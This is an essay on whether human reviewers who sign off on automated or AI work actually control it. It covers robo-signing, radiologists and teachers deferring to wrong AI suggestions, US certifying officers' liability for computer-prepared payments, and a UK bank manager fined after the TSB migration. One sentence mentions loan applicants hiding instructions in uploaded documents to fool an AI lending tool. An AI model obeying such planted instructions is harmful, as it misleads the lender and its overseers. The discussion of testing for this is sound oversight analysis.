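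The company DocX sold mortgage paperwork as a service. Its workers signed the name of a colleague, Linda Green, on documents that presented her as an officer of many banks. In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion over robo-signing and other abuses. DocX's founder went to prison, but most of the signers faced no charges. A false affidavit can be perjury, which carries a severe penalty, but signers could reasonably expect never to face it because most borrowers did not contest the foreclosure and nobody else had a reason to check the documents.

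Some engineers also sell the use of their seals. American engineers call it "plan stamping" when an engineer seals drawings for a fee without supervising the work. Missouri had made this a misdemeanour by the time of the Hyatt case, and the national council of licensing boards still hears of seals for sale online. In China, where construction firms need a certain number of registered engineers to qualify for work, some engineers rent out their registration to firms they do not work for. Seven government bodies began a campaign against the practice in 2018.

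Engineers can sell seals on drawings they haven't read because a customer who only wants a permit can't tell a careful seal from a careless one and may not care. If reading a set of drawings takes five hours at $150 an hour, an honest engineer has to charge $750, while one who doesn't read them can charge $100 and still make money. AI could increase the pressure to cut the engineer's review. The review is a small part of the bill when drawings cost thousands of dollars to prepare, but it becomes most of the bill once software produces them for almost nothing.

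### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Better enforcement could deal with signers who do not check, but it would do less about those who check and still miss the error. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the experimenters. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

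| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect harder mammograms. Also, a real system that was wrong 30% of the time would not stay in use for long.

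Later research is more favorable to AI in medicine, but it doesn't show that doctors are better at overseeing it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of over 100,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Patients can therefore benefit from AI even if radiologists seldom catch its mistakes, because it makes few. But in that case the improvement comes from the AI, and the radiologist's signature is weak evidence of who was in control.

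Sánchez also reports that doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice. In one study of colonoscopies, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before they started using AI, and in 22.4% when they worked without it after growing used to it. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, signers will become less able to check the machine's work as it does more of it.

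Doctors also make the opposite mistake of giving AI too little weight. In a trial of difficult diagnoses, the AI model GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, while doctors who could consult it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% scored by doctors who could not. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and did no better with them on average. They conclude that, unless doctors can correct such mistakes, most cases should go to either a doctor or the AI alone, and few to a doctor assisted by AI. Laws that require a doctor's signature on whatever the AI produces therefore prescribe an arrangement that Agarwal and colleagues would rarely choose.

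### Reviewers who caught most of the AI's mistakes

Worledge and colleagues found much better checking in a task from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the debtor does not respond, the company can ask the court for a default judgment. Court attorneys then have to verify over a dozen legal requirements, such as whether the company sued in time and whether it can prove that it owns the debt. A case file is about 55 pages long, and the attorneys have an average of four minutes per file.

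The court missed many defects even when no AI was involved. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment altogether. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had the most serious kind of defect, and the court had rejected none of those six.

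The researchers then built an assistant that recommends whether each requirement is satisfied and links to the supporting quotation or table, highlighted on the original page. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the evaluations came from students with the assistant and half from students without it.

Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on average across the requirements, and 25.9% faster. They accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most. They were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the differences may be due to chance. They also spotted 17 of 18 requests for too much money, while the other students spotted 11.

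There were few defective cases, and the students had more time than the court's attorneys and a checklist that the attorneys don't use. The assistant helped most when reviewers had to search many pages for a specific fact, such as the date of the last payment. Its benefit was less clear when they also had to reason about what they found, for example to decide whether the company had shown who owned the debt at each stage. With or without the assistant, students caught only half of the six cases in which the company had not shown this. Reviewers can easily check what the AI found by reading a highlighted quotation, but they can't as easily tell whether it overlooked something.

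### Teachers with the answers in front of them

People do not always catch errors even when they have something to check against. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five answers to an exercise and a list stating which were right. They told the teachers that a colleague or an AI system had given the work 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right and the fair grade was 8; for others, only one was right and the fair grade was 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

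When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave final grades that were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade. Those who thought it came from an AI were about 0.3 points (22%) further off. When the proposed grade was too generous, both groups were almost two points off, with no significant difference between them.

The AI label mattered less than the proposed grade. That grade was off by three points, and anyone could have found the right one by counting. Yet on average teachers left about half of the error or more in place, whoever had supposedly made it. Some may have had their own reasons for being stricter or kinder than the list implied. They also had little at stake, because the student was imaginary and the only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity.

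Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*) that teachers deferred to the AI more when it was harsh, even though they rated it as less fair and less competent than a colleague. If insurance doctors behave the same way, they will be least likely to correct the AI when it wrongly refuses a claim, the mistake that the state laws on denials are meant to prevent.

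### Where checking works

Reviewers do best when checking an answer is quicker than finding it. A law student can look at a highlighted date and see whether the AI read it correctly, but a radiologist who doubts a rating has to judge the whole image again, with the suggested rating already in mind. Worledge and colleagues recommend looking for other tasks where answers are quicker to check than to find, and suggest eviction cases, in which court staff have to search through leases and rent records.

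Checking a citation is also much quicker than finding one, and the Greek teachers could check a grade much faster than they could work one out. The important difference may be that the law students, unlike the lawyers and teachers, could not easily finish without considering each item. Their screen showed a question about every requirement in turn, with the evidence beside it. The teachers had to enter only one number and already had one in front of them. A lawyer can file a brief without opening any of the cases it cites, and Cigna's doctors could sign 50 denials at once. No experiment has compared these arrangements directly, but a court or an insurer could try the students' version cheaply, for example by making reviewers open the cited page before they can approve an item.

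People can also click through such steps if they don't have time to read. The research assistants who audited the Los Angeles cases took an average of 14 minutes per case, while the court's attorneys have four. Judging by the students' results, a reviewer with the assistant needs a little over four minutes for the seven requirements in the study, so attorneys using it might be able to check properly in about the time they already have. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which could also show whether reviewers stay alert as they get used to the tool. If the court gives each attorney more cases because the assistant is faster, attorneys may soon be short of time to check properly again.

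## How US law treats officials who certify payments prepared by computers

Many of the US officials who certify federal payments have had no time to review them individually since computers began preparing payments in bulk, around half a century ago. These certifying officers may still have to repay a wrong payment with their own money. They have probably been personally liable for work prepared by machines for longer than any other group that signs off on it.

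### What the officer answers for

When a federal agency owes money, it prepares a voucher that names the payee, the amount and the purpose. A certifying officer, normally an employee of that agency, certifies to the Treasury that the voucher is correct. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, the officer is responsible for the information in the voucher and its supporting records, for the arithmetic, and for whether the payment is a legal use of the fund it comes from. The officer must repay the money if the payment was wrong because the certificate was inaccurate or misleading, if the law prohibited the payment, or if the fund did not legally owe it.

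The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, sets out the officer's liability in *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006). The officer owes the money as soon as the wrong payment goes out, and the government need not try to recover it from the recipient first. Neither a superior's instructions nor a heavy workload is a defence. In a 1970 case, an agency asked an officer to certify expenses that it considered too confidential to describe to him. GAO told him he would be liable if he signed without knowing what they were.

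The principle dates from 1789. Nineteenth-century officials often handled cash and owed their jobs to political patrons, who could protect them from dismissal, according to JFMIP's *Assuring Accurate and Legal Payments*, a 1980 study by a joint programme of GAO, the Treasury and two other agencies. Holding officials personally liable for losses penalised them even if a patron protected their jobs. Today GAO concedes that nobody expects to recover several hundred thousand dollars from an official's salary, but believes that having to repay even part of a large loss "sends an important message".

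### Why someone else makes the payment

In the early twentieth century, the same person often prepared, examined and paid a voucher. In 1912, Congress barred disbursing officials from preparing and auditing their own vouchers. President Roosevelt moved most disbursing to the Treasury in 1933 and left certification with the agencies that spent the money. A 1941 law set out who was liable for what. GAO had asked for the law to create "the closest possible relationship between liability and fault".

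The agency's officer is accountable for the facts because the agency knows whether its supplier delivered the goods. The Treasury's disbursing officer is accountable for paying only on a properly certified voucher. A thief therefore has to deceive or corrupt people in two organisations.

Personal liability also gives certifying officers' objections some weight. In a 2004 case, certifying officers twice questioned a payment for food at an employee event, and GAO agreed that the agency could not use its funds for it. GAO said it considers certifying officers' views carefully because they, unlike other officials, are personally liable for the payment. They also have a legal right to ask the head of GAO, the Comptroller General, for a decision before they sign.

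### Two grounds for relief

An officer who has certified a wrong payment can ask for relief from the debt, and needs to satisfy only one of two tests:

1. The officer relied on official records, did not know the true facts, and could not have discovered them "by reasonable diligence and inquiry".
2. The agency took on the obligation in good faith, no statute specifically prohibited the payment, and the government received value for it.

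An officer can get relief under the first test for a mistake about the facts, and under the second for a payment that broke a rule but bought something useful, such as computer maintenance under a contract that someone had extended without authority. Under either test, the officer can still lose relief if the agency does not try hard enough to get the money back from the recipient.

The statute lets the Comptroller General, who heads GAO and works for Congress, decide whether to excuse an officer's mistake. In 1991, the Justice Department concluded that this violated the separation of powers. GAO went on deciding cases for years afterwards, but the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service says officers must now follow their own agency's procedures. The agency that set an officer's workload may therefore also decide whether that workload excuses a mistake.

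### A payment to the wrong company

GAO's *Comments on NSF Employee's Indebtedness Waiver* (1994) shows how the tests work. In December 1990, the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded a contract to the Aerospace Corporation, but an employee recorded the code for another contractor, the Aerospace Research Corporation, and that code went into the payment system.

The Aerospace Corporation finished the work the following June and sent its bill. The employee confirmed that the work was complete, and an examiner checked the bill against the contract and typed in the contract number and the amount. The computer used the code to look up the payee and prepared a payment to the wrong company. The certifying officer checked that the total matched the voucher and that funds were available, and certified the payment. NSF learned of the mistake in November, when the Aerospace Corporation called to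 ask about its payment. By then the other company had received $115,691. It did not return the money and later filed for bankruptcy.

The officer owed the $115,691. On the first test, he had relied on official records and had not known about the wrong code, but he had received both the voucher and the payment tape and could have seen that they named different companies. He would probably have failed the second test, because the government had received nothing from the company it paid.

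GAO granted relief anyway. The officer processed 3,000 to 4,000 payments a month, and GAO thought that examining the supporting papers for each one would be an undue burden. NSF's procedures required him only to compare the totals, and he had no reason to suspect that the system had failed.

This was generous. If the officer could read the names on the tape, and comparing two names took ten seconds, checking 4,000 payments would have taken about 11 hours a month. NSF later told the voucher examiners to compare the names, so it evidently thought the check was worthwhile.

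An earlier certifying officer at the Department of Transportation fared worse. In 1977, an employee stole more than $850,000 by adding his own name to six vouchers for public transport grants. Each voucher listed about ten payees. If the thief's name was there when the officer certified the voucher, the officer should have noticed a private individual among the transit agencies. If the thief added it later, the individual amounts could not have matched the total at certification, and the officer should have added them up. No one asked for the officer to be relieved of liability, and GAO told the department to collect from the officer whatever it could not recover from the thief.

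GAO says that a heavy workload is no excuse, but a large enough volume of payments changes what it regards as reasonable diligence. A person can easily read ten names, but the officer at NSF had thousands of payments a month and did not have to read the names.

### Permission to check only a sample

Examining every voucher was hard to justify even before computers prepared payments. If it costs $5 to examine a small voucher, and one in 100 overpays by $50, an agency that examines them all spends $5 for every 50 cents it saves. It would do better to examine a random sample, estimate the error rate, and look more closely only if the rate is high.

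In 1963, the General Accounting Office (GAO) ruled that checking only a sample of vouchers did not protect certifying officers from liability. According to the ruling, as quoted in a later GAO decision, an officer who certified all the vouchers knowing that some must be wrong, even without knowing which, "violates the spirit and intent, if not the letter" of the law. GAO accepted that sampling could save money overall but found no legal authority for it.

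The next year, Congress authorized agencies to examine only a sample of vouchers of up to $100. An officer who followed an approved sampling plan in good faith would not be liable for a voucher that the plan left unexamined, but the recipient of a wrong payment still had to return it. Congress later let GAO set the limit, which was $2,500 by the time of GAO's 2006 guide.

The statute openly allowed for some wrong payments going out without anyone looking at them, and it limited the size of each one.

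### From the payment to the system

Computers were soon making far more decisions than the people who checked payments by sampling had expected. Federal computers issued at least $26 billion a year in payments or payment authorisations that nobody reviewed, according to GAO's *Improvements Needed in Managing Automated Decisionmaking by Computers Throughout the Federal Government* (1976).

The JFMIP study examined 36 payment systems. In one, about 280 field offices sent time sheets to a central computer that paid more than 200,000 employees over $4 billion a year. The certifying officer saw none of the time sheets and certified the payroll from control totals, sums that should match at each stage. If records worth $10 million go in and payments worth $9.9 million come out, something is missing. But if the computer pays $3,000 to the wrong person, the total stays the same. The study described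 certified vouchers as "nothing more than cover sheets" for thousands and sometimes millions of payments.

GAO's *New Methods Needed for Checking Payments Made by Computers* (1977) proposed a different basis for certification. According to GAO's guide, evidence that automated payments are correct has to be about the system rather than each transaction. The officer should receive information showing that the system works, and someone should review the system at least once a year and check it after any major change. An officer seeking relief would still have to show that he had not been negligent, but GAO would now consider whether he had evidence, when he certified the payment, that the system was reliable.

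If an agency could not yet provide such evidence and a senior official stated in writing that effective controls could not be ready in time, GAO would not treat the lack of controls as negligence by the officer. But it would consider any failure by the officer to take reasonable steps towards better controls for future payments.

GAO maintains that the law has not changed. In a 2002 decision on a proposed attendance system, it wrote that the technology "does not alter the basic concepts of accountability", though whether an officer gets relief depends partly on whether it was reasonable to rely on the technology. In practice, the officer must meet three different standards.

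| How the agency examines payments | What protects the officer | Limit on each payment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff examine each voucher | Reasonable diligence over that voucher | None |
| Staff examine a sample | Good faith and an approved sampling plan | $2,500 (2006) |
| The officer relies on an automated system | Good reason to think the system works | None |

The officer at NSF was relieved of liability for a payment 46 times the sampling limit. GAO is stricter with officers who rely on clerks than with those who rely on computers. An officer must answer for his subordinates' mistakes unless neither he nor they could have discovered the truth with reasonable care. If a clerk on the NSF officer's staff had written down the wrong company by hand, the officer might well have had to repay the money.

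### New checks at the Treasury

Since 2025, the Treasury has been adding its own automated checks. President Trump's Executive Order 14249, *Protecting America's Bank Account Against Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2025), requires certifying officers to follow the Treasury's instructions on verifying payments before certifying them. It lists nine criteria for the Treasury to consider enforcing, including that the payee is alive and that the bank account is open and belongs to the payee. It also directs the Treasury to consider returning payments that fail the checks.

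The order leaves the certifying officer's legal duties in place but gives the Treasury more to do. The 1912 law had stopped disbursing officers from repeating the certifying officer's examination, and the Treasury mostly paid what agencies certified. The Treasury now also uses computers to check whether payments look right.

By July 2026, the Treasury had screened 885 million payments worth $2.77 trillion and flagged just over 4,900 of them, worth about $99 million, as payments to dead people (Altus, 2026, *Treasury intercepts nearly $99M in federal payments to deceased individuals*). That is about one payment in 180,000. The Treasury returned the flagged payments to the agencies before any money went out, according to SAN's *Treasury says it ended $99M in improper federal payments to deceased people*. An officer cannot read 180,000 vouchers but can easily look into one, so a filter like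 this could restore some human checking.

It finds only certain errors, however. The Treasury returned $175 million in payments to dead people in the 2026 fiscal year, according to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). GAO reports that agencies estimated their improper payments in the previous year at about $186 billion, roughly a thousand times as much. The new checks might also have missed the mistake at NSF. The Aerospace Research Corporation was a real company and presumably had a valid taxpayer number and its own bank account, so the payment could have passed unless someone compared it with the original contract.

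The Treasury already had a service called Do Not Pay, which checks payees against records of deaths, ineligible recipients and invalid bank accounts. Miskell (2026), testifying for the Treasury, said that in the 2024 fiscal year only 4% of federal programmes had completed the legal steps for full access, and blamed legal and administrative barriers and a lack of interest from agencies. *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* reports that the figure was 99% by the end of the 2026 fiscal year.

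Officers were personally liable for wrong payments throughout, yet most programmes had not obtained full access to data that would have exposed some of those payments. This is awkward for defenders of personal liability. A certifying officer usually cannot negotiate a data-sharing agreement, and one without access to the data can argue that reasonable diligence would not have revealed the error. The change was an order addressed to the heads of agencies, who could remove the barriers to access.

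A bill before the House of Representatives on June 8, 2026 would make certifying officers responsible for ensuring that their agencies had carried out the required checks. It would also require people who use Do Not Pay to make "an independent judgment" about whether to certify a payment (Congressional Record, 2026). Like Arizona's rule for medical directors, this requirement is weak if the officer has no time to form a judgment.

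### How often officers repay

There seems to be no public count of how many certifying officers have had to repay money, or how much, and compiling one is harder because relief is left to individual agencies. Repayment appears to be uncommon. GAO knew of no case in which an officer met either test and did not get relief, and by 2006 it very rarely issued the formal notices that warn officers of possible liability. But it refused relief in a 2004 case because the government had received nothing for its money.

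Even a small risk of a ruinous debt may make people careful. GAO calls the deterrent effect "certain if indeterminable", but it has no comparison with officials who are not liable to support this. A low number of repayments could mean that officers check well, that they get relief easily, or that agencies do not pursue them.

### Control, or only the signature?

Some certifying officers no longer control individual payments. At a Coast Guard finance centre that GAO described in 2005, the officer who approved the payment file could not alter it or open the vouchers behind it. The approval confirmed only that the Treasury had received the same totals the centre sent, which is a useful check on the transmission but does not show that the money was owed.

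Control over the system could make up for this, and the 1977 standard was a serious attempt to provide it. An officer who must have evidence that the system works has a reason to demand tests, and can refuse to certify without them. But the evidence will be about error rates. If testers examine 3,000 random payments and find no mistakes, the officer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. A payroll of 200,000 payments could still include almost 200 wrong ones. The officer certifies the whole payroll anyway, which is much like what GAO forbade in 1963.

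GAO did not always require proof that the payment system was working. Its decision on the NSF officer mentions no annual review of the system, and NSF had no written procedure for catching wrong codes. GAO granted him relief because he had no reason to suspect a fault, which is easier to show than a reason to trust the system. Two years later, in a Department of Veterans Affairs case, GAO again called for proof that the system was working and for reviews at least once a year. If officers can get relief without such proof, they have less reason to ask for it. GAO noticed a similar problem with lost cash, where an official in a sloppy office has a much better chance of relief than one in a well-run office.

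The certifying officer also depends on people who have more power over the system. JFMIP thought it unrealistic to hold only certifying and disbursing officers accountable, and proposed that each agency have a "System Assurance Officer" to tell certifying officers whether they could rely on the system. If the system failed, the assurance officer would have to certify the payments personally until it was fixed. Negligent designers, data-entry managers and others could face suspension or dismissal.

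That would have matched liability more closely to control, as the 1941 law was meant to do. But in 2000, GAO held that an agency cannot make other employees repay losses unless a statute allows it, even when they negligently give a certifying officer false information. An employee who enters the wrong code may be disciplined, but the certifying officer owes the money despite seeing only the total.

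I think the change preserved more accountability than a signature alone would provide, but less than the law's wording suggests. Certifying and paying are still separate, officers can still refuse to sign, and a wrong payment can still lead an agency to repair its system, as NSF did. Whether a particular officer has any control over automated payments depends mostly on how good the tests are and whether the officer can stop the payments when the tests fail.

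AI would make those tests harder to rely on. A payroll program applies the same rules until someone changes it, so last year's review is decent evidence about this month's payments. An AI model's accuracy can drift even if nobody has changed the software. An annual review would be too infrequent, and an officer would need fresh evidence whenever the model or the claims changed, just as a UK senior manager might need it to show that they took reasonable steps.

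## What counts as reasonable steps when a manager relies on AI

A US certifying officer is personally liable for a wrong payment and has to ask for relief. A UK senior manager is in a stronger position because the regulator has to prove that she did less than was reasonable. It is still unclear which steps are reasonable when she relies on an AI system, and the most useful precedent is an ordinary IT project that went wrong in 2018.

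### What the regulator must prove

Once the regulator has proved a breach in the manager's area, it must also show that she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from occurring or continuing, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Guidance on the duty of responsibility*. The word "continuing" matters for AI because a manager who reasonably approved a tool may still fail this test months later by leaving it running.

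Almost all of the 11 respondents to the FCA's consultation on the duty supported its approach, according to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility*. They were pleased that the FCA would not apply standards retrospectively and that a finding against the firm would not bind the manager. For example, if a bank settles a case because fighting it would cost too much, its head of lending can still argue that the bank broke no rule.

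The handbook chapter FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action* lists what the FCA considers when it judges a manager's steps. Several of the questions bear directly on AI:

- Did she know of problems in her area, or should she have known, and how quickly did she deal with them?
- If she delegated work, did she choose someone competent and keep an eye on how it was going?
- Did she understand the business she was responsible for, and ask for an explanation when she did not?
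- Did she get an independent expert opinion where she needed one?

Walker Morris' *The Duty of Responsibility and demonstrating reasonable steps* points out that the list is not exhaustive and that the standard is deliberately flexible. The standard varies with the size of the firm, the type of business and the manager's responsibilities.

The FCA compares a manager with a competent manager in the same post at the same time. Suppose a head of lending bought an AI tool early in 2025 and never tested whether applicants could fool it by hiding instructions in the documents they uploaded. If few lenders knew of the trick then, she may have acted reasonably. If her risk team warned her about it a year later and she still ordered no test, she can no longer defend herself by pointing to what people knew in 2025.

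The FCA's conduct rules add the idea of "personal culpability", which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says depends on whether the manager's conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below the standard that would be reasonable in the circumstances. "Deliberate" presumably means knowingly doing something wrong, because otherwise it would cover every conscious decision, including the decision to buy an AI system. An honest manager's accountability under both the conduct rules and the duty of responsibility therefore depends on whether she acted reasonably.

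### A letter of comfort at TSB

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, used to run on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to move TSB to a new version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build, test and run the platform. Carlos Abarca, who had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain, became TSB's chief information officer that October. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), he was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for TSB's relationship with SABIS.

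SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no contracts with them for this work. In October 2017, a risk report warned TSB's board that the bank still could not understand the risks it faced through SABIS. The same month, Abarca and other executives reported faults in the few services that TSB had already moved. Testing had missed some faults, and recovery had been too slow. By then, Abarca had helped persuade TSB to postpone the main migration planned for November. But he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could run the whole bank.

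On April 5, 2018, SABIS wrote to Abarca in reply to a request for "comfort" about the new platform. It said that a few tests were unfinished but that it felt comfortable they would reveal no cause for concern. It had asked the four suppliers it considered critical to confirm that they were ready. Three did so within a day, and the fourth on April 10. All but one of these assurances came with a list of outstanding tasks or tests. The PRA later described the assurances as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations".

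On April 12, TSB gave Lloyds notice and lost the option of running on a copy of the old system. SABIS finished the outstanding tests on April 17, but Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. That day he signed an attestation for the board that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed this to him. It ended: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." SABIS's earlier letter was in an online data room, but not in the board's papers.

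TSB moved its customers over the weekend of April 20–22. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking all failed to some extent, and all 550 branches had problems. Going back to the Lloyds system was practically impossible. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it. The bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and the two regulators fined it £48.65 million, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

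In April 2023, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, which was 15% of his annual income less a 30% discount for settling. It found that he had relied too heavily on SABIS's letter and had not checked whether SABIS had critically assessed its suppliers' promises. His conduct therefore fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

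Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested this reasoning. The PRA traced the technical problems mainly to configuration, capacity and coding, and did not explain how better answers from SABIS would have revealed them. It concluded that his failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but the case against him rested on what he failed to do beforehand. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the senior managers certification regime* notes that the PRA criticised the assurance he himself gave the board. Whether a manager can be liable for the failings of people who work for her remains open.

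### What a manager should ask before buying an AI model

Abarca had a written assurance from a supplier he knew well, and the contracts met the PRA's outsourcing rules. The PRA held that this was not enough, because a firm must also supervise a supplier in practice. By the same reasoning, a manager who buys an AI model cannot rely on the seller's word that it works.

| What Abarca relied on | What he could have asked | What the buyer of an AI model could ask |
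|---|---|---|
| SABIS's confidence about unfinished tests | What remains to be tested, and what were the results? | How did this version do on customers like ours, and where did it fail? |
| Confirmations that SABIS had collected from its suppliers | What were the caveats, and how did SABIS check the claims? | Whose model is the product built on, and who tests the product when that model changes? |
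| Contracts that met the outsourcing rules | Is SABIS managing its suppliers as it should? | Have we really had notice of updates, and did we test each one? |
| TSB's original view that SABIS was capable | After the faults in the first services, is it still capable? | What do mistakes in the pilot suggest about harder cases? |

Average accuracy can hide the answer to the first of these questions. Suppose a lending tool is right about 98% of ordinary applicants but only 60% of seasonal workers, who make up 4% of applicants. Its overall accuracy is 96.5%, which could reassure a buyer. A manager who lends to seasonal workers without asking how accurate the tool is for them has made much the same mistake as Abarca.

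She may not be able to get all the answers. TSB and SABIS belonged to the same group, so Abarca was probably better placed to demand information than a manager at a small bank buying from a large AI company. Addleshaw Goddard argues that detailed checks on a proprietary "black box" may not be realistic. But a bank can test a model without seeing inside it, by running old applications through it and comparing the results with what happened to the loans. If the supplier refuses to answer and the bank cannot run its own tests, the manager can restrict the tool to low-risk cases or decline to buy it. The PRA's view that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities" suggests she would have to consider these options.

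She should also avoid giving up her fallback too early. TSB gave notice to Lloyds before SABIS had finished its tests. A bank that dismisses its underwriters in the week it launches a lending tool is in a similar position, because it can no longer switch the tool off without stopping lending.

### Guidance on AI, and what it leaves out

On January 20, 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI in finance. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers need to avoid responsibility for harm that AI causes. The Committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it also seems to have heard that uncertainty about personal liability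 may be discouraging firms from using AI.

The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice on October 19. It drew them from its supervision of firms, its contact with industry and its programmes that help firms test AI, according to its *AI in financial services* (2026). A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists three subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*), which was essentially the PRA's complaint about Abarca.

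The FCA set out its expectations for agentic AI on November 24. It reminded regulated firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). It also expects firms to be transparent with customers (O'Hanlon, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, 2026). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) also addresses technology providers and social media platforms.

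These publications confirm who is responsible, which was already fairly clear, but a manager also needs to know how much checking is enough. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the October findings shine "little light on regulatory expectations" and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). The gap is more worrying if the FCA is about to punish people, and lawyers told Law360 that it was poised to act on failings in AI use it had detected at more than 200 firms (Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*).

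The FCA has a reason to be vague. If it required a validation report, an expert opinion and a quarterly review, managers would obtain all three and might then stop thinking about the tool. The same list would also suit a system that refuses mortgages much better than a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone similarly said that insurers need different controls for different uses of AI (Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*).

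But the FCA could specify the results it expects without prescribing documents. For example, it could say that a manager should know how often a lending tool is wrong for each main group of customers, and should be able to switch it off within a day. It could also publish how it would decide hypothetical cases, such as a good one that lawyers have already written.

Even limited guidance affects how easily a manager can defend a decision. The FCA has said it will not apply standards retrospectively, so it would have difficulty using an example from October 2026 against a decision made in 2025. But a manager who continues a practice after the FCA has publicly called it poor will find it much harder to defend.

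### A tool that fails one customer in 20

Addleshaw Goddard imagines a senior manager who approves an AI tool for deciding customers' cases. The tool tested well, and in a pilot it made decisions much faster. Advisers warned her that it might behave unexpectedly in some cases because of technical limits that nobody could yet overcome. Her firm put imperfect safeguards in place. After the launch, the average case takes two days instead of a month. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

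The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but thinks the question is open under the present rules. In her favour, she tested the tool, took advice and tried to reduce a risk that nobody could remove. The rules require reasonable steps, not perfect results. Of every 10,000 customers who use the service, 9,500 get their answer about four weeks earlier, which could matter a great deal to someone waiting for an insurance payment. If regulators punished every manager whose tool turned out to have a serious flaw, managers would reject useful tools as well as bad ones.

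The argument against her is that the other 500 customers did not agree to be made worse off so that everybody else could have a faster service, and that she launched the tool knowing it might fail in unexpected ways. The advice helps both sides, because it shows that she asked about the risk and that she was aware of it.

Whether the manager took reasonable steps depends largely on why the pilot did not reveal the problem. A 5% failure rate is easy to detect, because the chance of finding no failures among 60 randomly chosen cases is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Among 200 cases, it is less than one in 25,000. A pilot that looked good must therefore have been very small, measured speed without checking the decisions, or left out the kind of customer the tool fails, unless the tool changed afterwards. A manager who approved the tool because it was fast, without asking whether its decisions were right,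 has a weak defence. Her defence is much better if the pilot checked hundreds of decisions and a later update caused the failures.

The safeguards matter too. If the harmed customers belonged to a group she could have identified, such as people with unusual documents, she could have sent their cases to her staff. If these made up 10% of cases and each took 30 days, the average would rise from two days to 4.8, still far better than a month. If the failures followed no pattern that anyone could have spotted, she could not have done this.

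Finally, it matters when she stopped the tool. At 500 cases a week, it would harm about 25 customers in the first week and 500 over 20 weeks. Staff who rechecked 60 random decisions a week would probably find a failure in the first week. She might therefore have acted reasonably in approving the tool and still be at fault for most of the harm, because she did not check its decisions. Without these facts, knowing that the tool was "95% the same, 5% badly wrong" is not enough to decide whether she is liable.

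### When the file protects the manager

A manager who expects such questions will keep a file of validations, approvals and expert advice. The law firm Ropes & Gray tells firms they should be able to "evidence how AI governance operates in practice". Good records help a careful manager prove, years later, what she did, when memories have faded and the model no longer exists, and they also help her successor. But she may come to see the file as the goal, and keep adding to it while losing control over the system.

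TSB's executives collected extensive evidence that the bank was ready, using a grid of five rows and four columns with questions for each cell. Each head of a business area signed an attestation. Risk staff and internal auditors gave their opinions, and consultants wrote more than 40 reports during the project. The memo recommending that the bank go ahead was 972 pages long and would have taken over 32 hours to read at two minutes a page. It was dated April 14, four days before the board considered it.

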